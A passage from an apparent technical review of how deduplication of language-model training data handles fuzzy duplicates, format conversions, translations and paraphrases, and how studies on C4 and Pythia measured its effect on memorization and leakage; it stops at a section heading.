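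The researchers repeated the test with 50 of the SlimPajama passages and their actual fuzzy duplicates to check whether the canary results apply to real text. The value of ρ was 0.71 for edit distances of 1 to 10, 0.67 for 21 to 30, and 0.32 for 41 to 50. The value of 0.67 is well above the 0.40 for canaries with 25 tokens replaced, possibly because real changes are often close together, such as within one sentence, and so leave longer stretches intact.

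*Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), an earlier paper by the same team, found the same problem in the Pile. In a sample of passages with 32 to 1,024 exact copies, almost 30% also had a fuzzy duplicate with no more than four replaced tokens, and in 10% of cases the fuzzy duplicates outnumbered the exact ones. Carlini and colleagues counted only exact copies in the Pile, so their counts left out these fuzzy duplicates.

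### Which copies survive deduplication

The Imperial researchers estimated how many fuzzy duplicates a search for repeated 50-token strings would leave in SlimPajama. Each passage with 1,000 exact copies had about 2,500 fuzzy duplicates within an edit distance of 20 that shared no 50-token string with it. Within a distance of 30, there were about 6,000 such duplicates.

These estimates could be too high, because a real search compares every text with every other text. If one variant of a licence occurs 500 times, the search would remove most of those copies even though they don't match the version the researchers started from. But the estimates could also be too low, because the researchers counted a fuzzy duplicate as removed if it shared any 50-token string with the passage. In practice, the search would usually delete only the shared string, which could leave up to half of a 100-token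 copy.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, removed near-duplicates from a news corpus using MinHash with a threshold of 0.8 and fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on the rest. They then tested the model on passages that were absent from the remaining data but had altered copies in it. They had set the test to wrongly flag as training data 5% of passages with no copies of any kind, but it flagged 92% of the passages whose copies had a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7, and 99% of those whose copies had a similarity of 0.7 to 0.8.

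### Do the effects add up?

The 2,500 altered passages left in SlimPajama each have a ρ of at least 0.3, according to the Imperial study. If their effects add up, they contribute as much to memorization as 2,500 × 0.3 = 750 exact copies. With a ρ of around 0.7, as for real fuzzy duplicates, the total would be about 1,700. Deduplication could then reduce the exact copies from 1,000 to one and still leave most of the repetition.

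This assumes that the last fuzzy duplicate adds as much as the first. The Imperial researchers tested only nine at a time, so their results can't confirm it.

Some evidence suggests that the effects of many weak copies add up. In the fine-tuning experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, models reproduced text word for word after training on up to 2,000 copies with about half their tokens replaced. At a ρ of 0.13 to 0.19, 2,000 such copies would equal 260 to 380 exact ones, but the experiment doesn't show that the effect grows in proportion to the number of copies.

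The news experiment measured how much an exact copy adds when fuzzy duplicates are already present. Without fuzzy duplicates, the membership test had an AUC of 0.87 for distinguishing models trained on the exact passage from models trained without it. When both groups had also trained on fuzzy duplicates, the AUC fell to 0.75. The exact copy still had an effect, but it partly overlapped with the effect of the fuzzy duplicates. This overlap doesn't rule out adding up the copies, because extra exact copies also have diminishing effects on the AUC, and ρ accounts for that by expressing fuzzy duplicates as an equivalent number of exact copies.

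A model can also memorize more from a single copy later in training, as the Pythia experiments by Huang and colleagues suggested. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), the largest one-layer models could eventually memorize a new sequence after seeing it once. The amount of memorization from, say, 750 exact copies therefore depends on when the model sees them.

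The precise total may matter less than it seems. Carlini and colleagues found that the share of passages that can be extracted grows with the logarithm of the number of copies. If that holds here, going from one copy to 751 produces 96% of the increase from one to 1,000. If the total is ten times too high, the altered copies that survive deduplication equal only 75 exact copies. Together with the one remaining exact copy, they would still produce 63% of that increase. Deduplication would therefore leave much of the risk for these passages even if the effects of the altered copies only partly add up.

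A more serious problem is that ρ is based on the score for a whole passage, so it doesn't distinguish between tokens. In the commune articles, each copy gives a different name and population, so thousands of copies reinforce the template without teaching the model any particular commune's population. Similarly, a thousand versions of a hospital letter could teach a model the standard wording but not any particular patient's diagnosis. By contrast, when websites republish a news story with small edits, the copies reinforce nearly every token of the original. An auditor should therefore check which tokens stay the same across the surviving copies before using ρ to estimate a privacy risk.

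### Larger models and longer training

The values of ρ come from small models and short training runs. Ten copies in 8.8 million tokens is one copy per 880,000 tokens, while 2,500 copies in SlimPajama is about one per 250 million. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies had less effect in a larger corpus. Since ρ compares fuzzy duplicates with exact ones, spreading copies more thinly would change it only if the model forgot one kind faster than the other. The Imperial experiments did not test whether this happens.

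The evidence on model size is mixed. GPT-Neo 125M had a slightly higher ρ than the 1.3B and 2.7B versions, which suggests that larger models may learn relatively less from fuzzy duplicates. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, found signs of the opposite. They altered documents in ways such as dropping 5% of the words or capitalizing every other letter, then compared how the original and the altered version would each change a model's parameters. The two changes were much more alike in more capable models than in weaker ones, where they were sometimes no more alike than changes from unrelated documents. The comparison measures the direction of a single training step, not memorization, but it suggests that a large model could treat an altered copy more like an exact one.

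Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues also found that larger models were generally better at reconstructing a text from altered copies. But larger models also memorize exact copies more easily, and the researchers didn't compare the two effects. It is therefore unclear whether ρ would be higher or lower in a current commercial model than in the models tested.

The SlimPajama counts are scaled up from 5% of the corpus, which assumes that the copies are evenly spread. That is reasonable because the corpus was in random order. But the researchers deliberately chose passages with many exact copies, and they don't expect a randomly chosen passage to have many fuzzy duplicates. The counts are therefore of little use for estimating how many fuzzy duplicates there are of a private email that appears on one website.

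Chatbot logs could still contain fuzzy duplicates of private text. In an Imperial College news article, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, Ntumba (2026) describes colleagues who each ask a chatbot for help with the same confidential project. If the developer trains on those conversations, every prompt could pass deduplication because no two are identical. The risk is greatest if people paste in the same paragraphs with small edits. If they describe the project in their own words, the prompts share fewer tokens, so each should add less to the memorization of the others. The study did not test chat logs.

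### Copyright traps

Publishers could use mosaic memory to find out whether a developer has trained on their work. A copyright trap is a unique artificial passage that a publisher hides from readers in its web pages but leaves for web crawlers to collect. If a model gives the passage an unusually high probability, the developer probably trained it on those pages. Earlier traps needed about 1,000 exact copies of a 100-token passage, which ordinary deduplication of repeated strings would remove.

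Shilov and colleagues therefore tested traps made of fuzzy duplicates. They fine-tuned CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on books containing ten copies of each trap. The AUC was 0.90 with exact copies and 0.87 with four tokens replaced in each copy, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. When the four changes were at random positions, the longest string shared by any two copies of a trap averaged 61 tokens, so a search for repeated 50-token strings would often find the trap. Spacing the changes evenly reduced this length to 41 tokens and lowered the AUC slightly, to 0.86.

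A developer who knows about the traps could still look for them, and quality filters might remove some by accident. The experiment also used little training data, so a publisher would probably need many more than ten copies to leave a detectable trace in a full-size model. The researchers warn that someone could use the same method to plant misinformation that deduplication would miss.

### The cost of stricter matching

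A developer could search for shorter repeated strings, such as 20 tokens instead of 50. This would catch more fuzzy duplicates, but five evenly spaced changes in a 100-token passage would still prevent a match. In SlimPajama, thousands of fuzzy duplicates per passage would remain at edit distances of 20 to 50, where ρ is still at least 0.2. Deduplicating at 20 tokens would also delete more quotations and standard phrases.

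MinHash run on passages instead of whole documents would need a much lower threshold than usual to catch altered copies. When the Imperial researchers replaced five random tokens in a 100-token canary, about 80 of its 97 four-token sequences survived. The Jaccard similarity was therefore about 0.70, below the common threshold of 0.8, even though such a copy has a ρ of 0.73. With ten replacements, the similarity falls to about 0.51.

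Edit distance identifies these copies more reliably but takes far more computation. The SlimPajama scan took 96 hours on 80 processors to search 5% of the corpus for a few hundred passages. Searching the whole corpus for the same passages would take about 80 days on that hardware, and SlimPajama contains more than 50 million passages with at least 100 exact copies. The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* saves computation by measuring edit distance only between documents that MinHash has already matched, so it can't find an altered passage shared by two otherwise different documents. A full scan is more practical for a developer with a short list of texts to protect, such as song lyrics named in a complaint, because it compares the corpus only with those texts.

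## Copies in other formats, languages and wordings

The same magazine article can enter a training corpus as a web page, as a PDF of the printed issue and as a transcript of someone reading it aloud. Each conversion changes the article's tokens, so a search for duplicates may not identify them as copies. Translations and paraphrases keep only the meaning, and researchers disagree about how much such copies matter.

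### What each route changes

The table shows how the opening of the lighthouse sentence might look after each kind of conversion. LaTeX is a typesetting language used for many scientific papers.

| Route | Typical changes | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Menus and adverts around the text | Home > Visit > The lighthouse at Hallan Point opened in 1871 |
| Scanned PDF | Misread letters, words split at line ends, page headers in mid-sentence | The light- house at Hallan 12 HARBOUR GUIDE Pomt opened in I87l |
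| LaTeX source | Commands mixed with the text | `The lighthouse at Hallan~Point\footnote{Now automatic.} opened in 1871` |
| E-book | Note markers, curly quotation marks, invisible hyphens | The lighthouse at Hallan Point[3] opened in 1871 |
| Subtitles | Time codes and short lines | 00:02:31 The lighthouse at 00:02:33 Hallan Point opened 00:02:35 in 1871 |
| Speech transcript | No punctuation, misheard names, numbers as words | the lighthouse at Alan Point um opened in eighteen seventy one |

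A small change to a text can cause a larger change in its tokens. A misread word such as "Pomt" is not in the model's vocabulary, so the tokenizer may split it into several tokens. Time codes interrupt a subtitle file every few words, so the file may never share a 50-token string with the script it came from.

The same formula can be encoded differently even between web pages. The fraction a/b is `\frac{a}{b}` in LaTeX and `<mfrac><mi>a</mi><mi>b</mi></mfrac>` in MathML, a markup language for formulas, and some sites show it as a picture. According to Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, the usual text extraction tools often drop or garble equations, so two copies of a proof can lose different parts.

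Formats also divide a text differently. Suppose a website publishes a book as 30 pages, one per chapter, and the corpus also contains the whole book as a PDF. Even if both texts are free of errors, each page contains only about a thirtieth of the PDF's shingles. Their Jaccard similarity is therefore about 0.03, which is too low for a near-duplicate search based on that measure to pair them.

Running the same conversion twice can also give different results. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) built a corpus from 26 crawls of German university websites and extracted text from the PDFs with optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from page images. They later downloaded a sample of the PDFs again and reran OCR. For files that were byte-for-byte identical to the originals, the new text matched the stored text only 36% of the time. One reason is that a neural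 OCR model's output can vary with the hardware and with how the software groups pages for processing.

Most of these differences were small. The median similarity between old and new text was above 0.9, even though some files had changed since the crawl. MinHash would usually match two versions this similar, but a hash of the full text would not. Developers should therefore remove identical files before running OCR, as Idahl and colleagues did. This cut 84.9 million PDF captures to 15.0 million files and avoided creating several slightly different texts from one file.

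Two scans of the same page also usually differ, according to *Institutional Books* (2026), a pipeline for cleaning scanned library books. The pipeline compares pages by simhash, a 128-bit code in which each bit reflects a majority vote among the page's short sequences. A few errors flip only a few bits, so the pipeline treats two pages as duplicates if their codes differ by six bits or fewer. Rows of dots in tables and lists can dominate the vote and give unrelated pages similar codes.

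### A scanning error every 20 tokens

Suppose a corpus contains a clean 100-token passage and a scanned copy with errors at the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th tokens. For simplicity, assume each error replaces one token with another. The longest run the two versions share is 19 tokens, so a search for repeated 50-token strings finds no match between them.

Each version has 96 five-token shingles. Each of the five errors changes five shingles, which leaves 71 in common. The versions have 96 + 96 − 71 = 121 distinct shingles, so their Jaccard similarity is 71/121, or 0.59. MinHash with 450 bands of 20 values would detect this pair about 1% of the time. The looser setting of 14 bands of 8 would detect it 18% of the time, but a pipeline that then requires a similarity of 0.8 would still keep both copies.

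A scanned copy with scanning errors should still have most of an exact copy's effect on memorization. In the canary experiments, a copy with five replaced tokens had roughly 0.7 to 0.8 of the effect of an exact copy (ρ), and a copy with a random token inserted between 20-token blocks had 0.83. Ten scans with similar errors would therefore add about as much memorization as seven or eight exact copies. However, those experiments didn't use real scanning errors, and an error that splits a word into several tokens could have a different effect.

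The same arithmetic gives the accuracy a scan needs for MinHash to match it to a clean copy. If a share e of the words is wrong at random, a five-word shingle has no errors with probability q = (1 − e)⁵, and the scan's similarity to the clean copy is about q / (2 − q). A similarity of 0.8 requires an error rate below 2.3% of words, or about one wrong letter in 200 if words have five letters. If both copies are scans, each can have only half as many errors.

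### Tests on real copies

Few studies can measure how many duplicates a search missed, because nobody knows how many there were. With old newspapers, people can find all the copies by reading a few days of news, because local papers printed stories from news agencies within a day or two of each other. In *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, by Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022), trained readers grouped the front-page articles from 973 American newspapers on four days between 1930 and 1974.

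Articles from the same source had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.23 with five-word shingles, and 19% of the pairs shared no ten-word sequence. OCR errors caused some of the mismatch, but editors had also shortened many of the stories, and the averages don't separate the two causes. MinHash at any of the usual settings would almost never match a pair with a similarity of 0.23.

The researchers then scored several methods on how well their groups matched the readers' groups, where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is what random grouping would give. MinHash, using only ten hash functions, scored 73.7. Computing the exact word overlap of every pair scored just 75.0, so more hash functions would not have helped much. The main problem is that word overlap is a poor measure of whether two noisy texts are copies.

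There is less direct evidence about copies in different formats. Idahl and colleagues compared the German texts in their corpus with the German parts of two others, FineWeb2 (web pages) and FinePDFs (PDFs). The table shows how many of their documents had at least one possible match under MinHash with 14 bands of 8 hashes.

| German documents in RefinedGAW | Possible match in FineWeb2 | Possible match in FinePDFs |
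|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 11.32% | 0.44% |
| PDFs | 3.11% | 15.57% |

Matches between formats are rare. This could mean that universities seldom publish a text both ways, or that MinHash misses the copies when they do, and the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right. A better test would start with articles known to exist in both formats and count how many pairs MinHash finds. Idahl and colleagues removed duplicates from their web pages and PDFs separately, and warn that text repeated across the two formats may inflate their totals.

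Their data does show how much two PDF pipelines can differ. Across the whole collection, 9.74% of the PDFs came from a web address that also appears in the German part of FinePDFs, but only about 0.14% had the same text as a FinePDFs document, even ignoring case, spacing and punctuation. Some files may have changed between the crawls, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap. MinHash found possible matches for 8.14%, so it connects many copies that exact comparison misses. In a sample of the German PDF matches that were not identical, 59% had a true similarity of at least 0.8.

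The choice of text-extraction tool also matters for web pages. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran three common tools on the same crawl, then filtered and deduplicated each version separately. They combined the results and kept one version of each page, but a second search for near-duplicates still removed 7% to 8% of the tokens. They suggest that if pages A and B are near-duplicates, one run may keep A and another may keep B, so the combined data contains both. The second search shows that some copies still match after passing through different tools, but it doesn't show how many copies it missed.

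Li and colleagues could match the three versions of a page because each capture had an identifier. Developers who merge public datasets may not have these identifiers. FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and Nemotron-CC all draw on Common Crawl, but each uses a different one of these three tools, so a merged corpus could contain the same page in three slightly different forms.

Extracting text can make copies harder to match, even when the same tool is used on both. Fröbe, Hagen and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection*, studied 186,819 pairs of web pages whose owners had declared the same main address for both, a sign that the content should be nearly the same. They extracted the text in five ways and measured how many eight-word sequences each pair shared.

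Boilerpipe, a tool that tries to keep only the main article, made 55% of the pairs identical, compared with about 16% when the researchers kept the full text, including menus. But Boilerpipe also left 26% of the pairs with nothing in common, and Trafilatura, the tool used for FineWeb, left 27%. When the researchers checked pairs where extraction had greatly changed the similarity, in most cases the tool had extracted the wrong part of a page, and comparing the full text gave the right answer. Searching both the full and the extracted text would find more copies than searching either alone.

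None of these four studies tested subtitles or speech transcripts. A transcript with one misheard word in 20 is as similar to the original as the scan in the example above, and spelled-out numbers and missing words lower the similarity further.

### Normalization

Normalization can undo some format changes. Before comparing texts, Idahl and colleagues lowercased them, standardized numbers and spaces, and removed punctuation and accents. These steps allow an e-book to match a web page that has different quotation marks or line breaks. They don't correct misread letters or remove a page header from the middle of a sentence.

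Hyphens at line ends need a separate rule because removing the hyphen from "light- house" still leaves two words. Joining the two parts fixes this, but it also turns "well-known" into "wellknown" if the line breaks there. Deleting all spaces and hyphens before comparing characters avoids both problems. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), an earlier dataset of scanned library books, grouped volumes by simhash and then compared their character counts without spaces, line breaks or hyphens, so that two printings with different layouts would have the same length.

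Correcting spelling errors introduced by scanning made little difference in the newspaper test. Silcock and colleagues tried replacing every word with the nearest dictionary entry and, separately, comparing sequences of characters instead of words. Overlap methods still did much worse than their neural methods. Spelling correction can't restore a paragraph that an editor cut, and it may replace an unusual surname with a common word.

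Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a language model to rewrite every formula on mathematical pages as LaTeX, remove menus and correct typing errors before running MinHash. This should make more copies match, but they did not report how many. A language model can also make unrequested changes, so a developer should check that it rewrites two copies of the same page in the same way.

### Matching by work

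A catalogue record can connect two copies whose text no longer matches. Many scholarly articles have a DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers register, and most commercial books have an ISBN. If a scan and an e-book both have an identifier for the same work, the developer can keep the better version without comparing their text. The developer can also match a translation to its original if the catalogue links them.

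An ISBN belongs to an edition in a particular format, so the hardback, paperback and e-book of a novel normally have different ISBNs. A preprint and the published article often have different DOIs. The developer therefore needs a table that groups the identifiers by work. An identifier in a document may also belong to a different work, since book reviews often include the ISBN of the book reviewed and reference lists often include the DOIs of the papers cited.

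Older books have no ISBN, so *Cleaning Dirty Books* (2021) searched for duplicates among 96,635 scanned volumes by grouping them by author and comparing the books within each group. Titles vary between editions, so the method required only an approximate title match. The overlap was usually close to 100% between two copies of the same book and close to 0% between different books, so a threshold of 50% separated them easily.

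The main difficulty was anthologies, and the search found 11,382 of them. A volume of collected novels overlaps with each novel in it, so it can link them all into one cluster, from which a pipeline would keep only one book. The researchers identified each anthology from the titles and lengths of the books it overlapped with, and filtered the anthologies out first.

Matching by work can't find copies that have no identifier, and a chapter on a fan site or a poem in a forum post usually has none. These may be the copies a developer most needs to find. But once a developer has identified a book from a catalogue, they can search the rest of the corpus for passages from its cleanest version.

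### Embedding-based deduplication

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, with similar texts getting similar lists. Software usually compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. SemDeDup, a method from 2023, uses embeddings to remove semantic duplicates in four steps:

1. Run every document through a pretrained model to get its embedding.
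2. Sort the embeddings into clusters of nearby ones.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair within each cluster.
4. Link the pairs above a chosen threshold and keep one document from each linked group.

Clustering greatly reduces computation, but the search misses any pair that falls into different clusters. Silcock and colleagues compared 10 million articles without clustering. On one graphics processor, computing the embeddings took almost nine hours and comparing them took three. For 10 billion documents, computing the embeddings would take a thousand times as long, which is feasible with many processors. Comparing them would take a million times as long, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of documents.

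On the newspaper articles, embeddings scored 91.5, much better than word overlap. Adding a slower model that reads two articles together raised the score to 93.7. But the researchers had trained their embedding model to recognize copies, using pairs of articles that readers had labelled. The standard model they started from, trained to recognize similar meaning, scored only 70, below word overlap. Articles with similar meanings aren't necessarily copies, since two reporters can write separate accounts of the same fire.

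The trained model also found far more duplicates than MinHash on the modern web. In RealNews, it found 323,913 groups of copied articles, while MinHash found 30,844 at a threshold of 0.8. In a sample of 50 groups that only the trained model had found, 20% were wrong, often because one article was an updated version of another. For patents, the error rate was 4%. Many patents in the data were machine-translated into English, which produced some of the noisy duplicates.

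A false match deletes text that exists nowhere else. The trained model put articles such as obituaries and crime reports into very large groups because they follow a template, and the researchers ignored these groups. A pipeline that kept one article from each group would delete most of the obituaries, even though they describe different people. The model also reads only the first 512 tokens of an article, so it can't detect a passage copied into the second half of a long one. Word overlap is a useful check on these matches, but only for copies in the same language with similar wording.

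### How much do paraphrases add?

Removing semantic duplicates reduces verbatim leakage only if models learn the wording of a text from other texts with the same meaning. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* tested this by having three language models paraphrase each 100-token canary, then measuring how much the paraphrases added to GPT-Neo 1.3B's memorization of the original.

| Model that wrote the paraphrases | Single tokens shared with the original | Four-token sequences shared | ρ |
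|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 37 | 8 | 0.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 56 | 16 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 73 | 29 | 0.34 |

The paraphrases that shared the most words with the original added the most to memorization. Replacing 20 of the 100 tokens with random words, which damages the meaning, also gave a ρ of 0.34, so a garbled copy can add as much as a good paraphrase. Shilov and colleagues conclude that models memorize mainly from shared tokens and that meaning probably plays a limited role. They suggest that searching more strictly for similar wording may improve training efficiency more than searching for similar meaning.

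The table doesn't fully separate the two explanations. It has only three sets of paraphrases, and a set that keeps more of the original words probably keeps more of the original meaning too. The comparison with random words is stronger evidence, because the random words change the meaning but leave most of the wording in place. The researchers warn that a larger model trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

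### Translations and very large corpora

Besides altering English documents, Kazdan and colleagues translated 1,000 of them into Chinese, French and German and compared the gradients of each original and its translations. A text's gradient determines how a training step on it would change the model's parameters. As with the altered copies, the gradients were more alike in more capable models. The researchers therefore argue that the more capable a model is, the more it treats a translation like an exact duplicate.

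They also looked for texts with similar meaning in about 190 million deduplicated documents from FineWeb-Edu. In random samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents, they used embeddings to measure how similar each document was to its nearest neighbor. Up to about a million documents, the similarity rose slowly and predictably with sample size. Beyond 10 million, it rose much faster. In a corpus of text written by language models, the faster rise began at about a tenth of that size.

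Some of this rise may come from near-duplicates that deduplication missed. If a document has one such copy in the corpus, a random 1% sample that includes the document has a 1% chance of including the copy, while a 50% sample has a 50% chance. Such pairs would therefore appear mainly in the largest samples, as the extra similarity did. Checking the word overlap of the closest pairs would show how many are paraphrases rather than near-duplicates.

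Kazdan and colleagues use a simple formula to describe the combined effect. Suppose a corpus has n documents that express K different meanings equally often, and a is the share of a document's training signal that depends on its meaning and not its wording. The corpus then provides about as much independent training signal as this number of unrelated documents:

n / (1 + a(n − 1)/K)

For 10 million documents with one million meanings, the effective size is 10 million documents if a is 0, 5 million if a is 0.1, and about 0.9 million if a is 1. The same corpus is effectively smaller for a model that depends more on meaning. To test how such repetition affects performance, the researchers trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on limited sets of documents. These models were too small to recognize semantic duplicates, so the researchers used exact repeats, which they describe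 as a worst case. The larger models lost more performance.

### Why similar updates do not yet mean verbatim leakage

If a model takes one small training step on a translation, its loss on the original falls by roughly the learning rate times the dot product of the two texts' gradients. When those gradients are similar, training on the French version of an article makes the English version slightly more probable. Extraction, however, requires a high probability for nearly every token in the passage. If training on the translation raises the average probability per token from 50% to 52%, a 50-token passage becomes about seven times as likely, but its probability is still below one in a hundred trillion.

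The gradient comparison also covers a whole document, so it doesn't show which tokens became more probable. A French version of the lighthouse sentence would still contain "Hallan Point", "1871" and "214". If the model learned these from the translation, the gradients could become more alike even if it learned no English phrasing.

The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Shilov and colleagues measured how well models remembered particular wording, but only tested models with up to about 3 billion parameters. Kazdan and colleagues tested more capable models but did not measure extraction. *OWL* (2025) tests whether existing models can recall translated passages from well-known books. But the training data of many such models is secret and may include published translations of the same books, so a model could have learned each language version separately.

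An experiment that could settle the question would use new passages that have never been online, with translations and paraphrases made for the purpose. The researchers would randomly assign each passage to one of these groups:

- no copies of any kind
- one exact copy
- one exact copy and many translations
- one exact copy and many paraphrases that share few words with it
- one exact copy and many garbled versions that share most of its words
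- translations only
- many exact copies, to convert the other results into ρ

They would then train models of several sizes from scratch on the same corpus and measure the probability of each passage's exact English wording and how well the model answers questions about its content. If Shilov and colleagues are right, the translations and low-overlap paraphrases should have a ρ near zero at every model size. If ρ rises with model size, large models learn wording from meaning, and a developer who wants to prevent verbatim output would have to remove those too. If only the answers improve, removing translations and paraphrases would help protect facts but do little to prevent verbatim output.

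## How to check whether deduplication reduced leakage

The most direct check is to train one model on the original data and another on the deduplicated data, then run the same leakage tests on both. This takes roughly twice the training compute, and the best-known comparisons rely on two sets of models. In the first set, from 2021, deduplication reduced the amount of training text in the models' unprompted output by a factor of 6 to 20. In the second, from 2023, it made almost no difference.

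### The C4 models

Lee and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each of three versions of C4: the original, one without near-duplicate documents, and one without repeated 50-token strings. They generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt and measured the share of tokens that belonged to a 50-token string copied from the training data. After one epoch of training, the share was 1.93% for the original data, 0.19% without near-duplicate documents, and 0.14% without repeated strings.

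The reduction in copying depends on how long the models train. Removing near-duplicate documents cut copying tenfold after one epoch, which is the figure people usually cite, and sixfold after two. After the second epoch, the share of copied text had fallen to 1.57% for the original data and risen to 0.26% and 0.17% for the two deduplicated versions.

Lee and colleagues also prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of documents. When a document had duplicates in C4, the model trained on the original data closely reproduced the true continuation more than 40% of the time. Both models trained on deduplicated data still copied these documents more often than documents without duplicates. The researchers took this as a sign that stricter deduplication may be necessary.

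Kandpal and colleagues compared two of the same models, one trained on the original data and one trained on data with repeated strings removed. A million samples from the original model contained 1,427,212 distinct 400-character strings from the training data, while a million from the deduplicated model contained 68,090, a 21-fold reduction. They then tested whether an attacker could pick out the copied text using the same membership scores as in their copy-count experiment. Deduplication lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.67 for the score based on compressed size, but barely changed it for the score based on a second language model, from 0.88 to 0.87.

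The deduplicated model produced much less training text, but an attacker could recognize that text almost as well. This is surprising because the same scores worked only about as well as guessing for single-copy text in a smaller model. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the few training texts a deduplicated model still produces may be unusual in ways that make them easy to detect. Some may also have altered copies that the string search missed.

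Carlini and colleagues prompted all three models with C4 texts and sorted the results by the number of copies in the original data. For texts with fewer than 35 copies, removing repeated strings lowered the share extracted from 3.6% to 1.2%. Deduplication helped only for texts with up to about 100 copies, and texts with at least 408 copies were significantly easier to extract than those with fewer. The researchers attribute this to the removal missing copies that would count as duplicates under another reasonable definition. Predictable text may also contribute, since some heavily repeated C4 texts are mostly blank space.

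These three studies tested the same models, so they do not independently confirm one another. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, calls deduplication standard practice and cites Lee and colleagues and Kandpal and colleagues for its effect on memorization. Much of the evidence for that effect therefore comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter model per version of C4.

### The Pythia models

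In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained two sets of models, one on the Pile and one on a deduplicated version. Each set had eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Removing near-duplicate documents, using MinHash with a threshold of 0.87, cut the Pile from 334 billion tokens to 207 billion. Every model trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the standard models went through about 90% of their data, while the deduplicated models went through theirs about 1.45 times.

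This biases the comparison against deduplication. The standard models trained on a text with ten copies in the Pile nine times on average, and the deduplicated models trained on it 1.45 times if the search found every copy. For a text with only one copy, the averages were 0.9 times for the standard models and 1.45 times for the deduplicated models, about 60% more. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) notes that the second pass contains the same documents but not necessarily the same sequences, because the software can divide the text at different points. Most passages would still repeat, some with different text around them.

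*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) tested memorization by giving models the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and checking whether they produced the next 32. Models trained on deduplicated data memorized slightly less of their data, and the researchers suggest that their extra half epoch of training may have offset the benefit of deduplication.

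Even this small reduction may partly reflect the counting method. If each model's score is the share of its own training data that it memorized, a memorized licence with 100 copies can count up to 100 times for the standard model but only once for the deduplicated one. The share could then fall even if both models had memorized the same texts.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) measured leakage with an extraction attack in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens and searched them for 50-token strings of training text. Deduplication raised the share of copied output from 0.453% to 0.578% for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, and from 0.548% to 0.596% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The number of distinct copied strings also rose by about 3% in both.

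The researchers then estimated how many distinct strings they would find if they kept generating, based on how often new ones were still appearing. By this estimate, deduplication reduced the total by 5% for the smaller model and left it unchanged for the larger one. The estimate is very rough. For GPT-Neo 6B it gave 3.6 million strings, but a run 500 times as long found more than 30 million, so a 5% difference is weak evidence of a reduction.

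*AttenMIA* (2026) tested the same Pythia models with a membership test that uses attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. Deduplication changed the test's AUC by no more than about 0.03. For code from GitHub, the AUC was 0.99 with and without deduplication.

*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) tested the standard and deduplicated versions of Pythia 2.8B on 500 documents from the Pile that contained an email address or telephone number. Each model received the text just before the address or number and generated 32 continuations. A document counted as leaked only if the model produced the correct address or number after that text but not after unrelated text. The standard model leaked 12.8% of the documents and the deduplicated model leaked 14.0%.

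Before the check with unrelated text, 77 documents leaked from both models, 9 from the standard model only and 13 from the deduplicated model only. Maricato warns that the test could have missed a reduction of a few percentage points. The paired counts suggest a tighter limit, since the usual approximation gives a range for the true change from a reduction of 1 percentage point to an increase of 2.6 percentage points. This range ignores differences between training runs.

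The standard model was not trained on about a tenth of the Pile, so the comparison may slightly understate the benefit of deduplication. If that model missed a tenth of the 500 documents and leaked none of those, its leak rate for the rest would be about 19%, compared with 18% for the deduplicated model. Even with this correction, deduplication gave little protection to these addresses and numbers.

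### The results side by side

The C4 rows for Lee and colleagues give the results after two epochs.

| Study | Model and data | What deduplication removed | Measure | Original | Deduplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 1.5B, C4 | Near-duplicate documents | Copied share of unprompted output | 1.57% | 0.26% |
| Lee and colleagues | 1.5B, C4 | Repeated 50-token strings | Copied share of unprompted output | 1.57% | 0.17% |
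| Kandpal and colleagues | 1.5B, C4 | Repeated 50-token strings | Distinct 400-character strings in a million samples | 1,427,212 | 68,090 |
| Kandpal and colleagues | 1.5B, C4 | Repeated 50-token strings | Best membership AUC | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1.5B, C4 | Repeated 50-token strings | Prompted extraction, texts with under 35 copies | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Biderman and colleagues | 12B, the Pile | Near-duplicate documents | Training sequences completed for 32 tokens | 1.62% | Slightly lower |
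| Nasr and colleagues | 1.4B, the Pile | Near-duplicate documents | Copied share of output | 0.453% | 0.578% |
| Nasr and colleagues | 1.4B, the Pile | Near-duplicate documents | Estimated total of distinct 50-token strings | 4.37 million | 4.15 million |
| Nasr and colleagues | 6.9B, the Pile | Near-duplicate documents | Copied share of output | 0.548% | 0.596% |
| *AttenMIA* | Several sizes, the Pile | Near-duplicate documents | Membership AUC on GitHub code | 0.99 | 0.99 |
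| Maricato | 2.8B, the Pile | Near-duplicate documents | Documents that leaked an email address or telephone number | 12.8% | 14.0% |

### Why the results disagree

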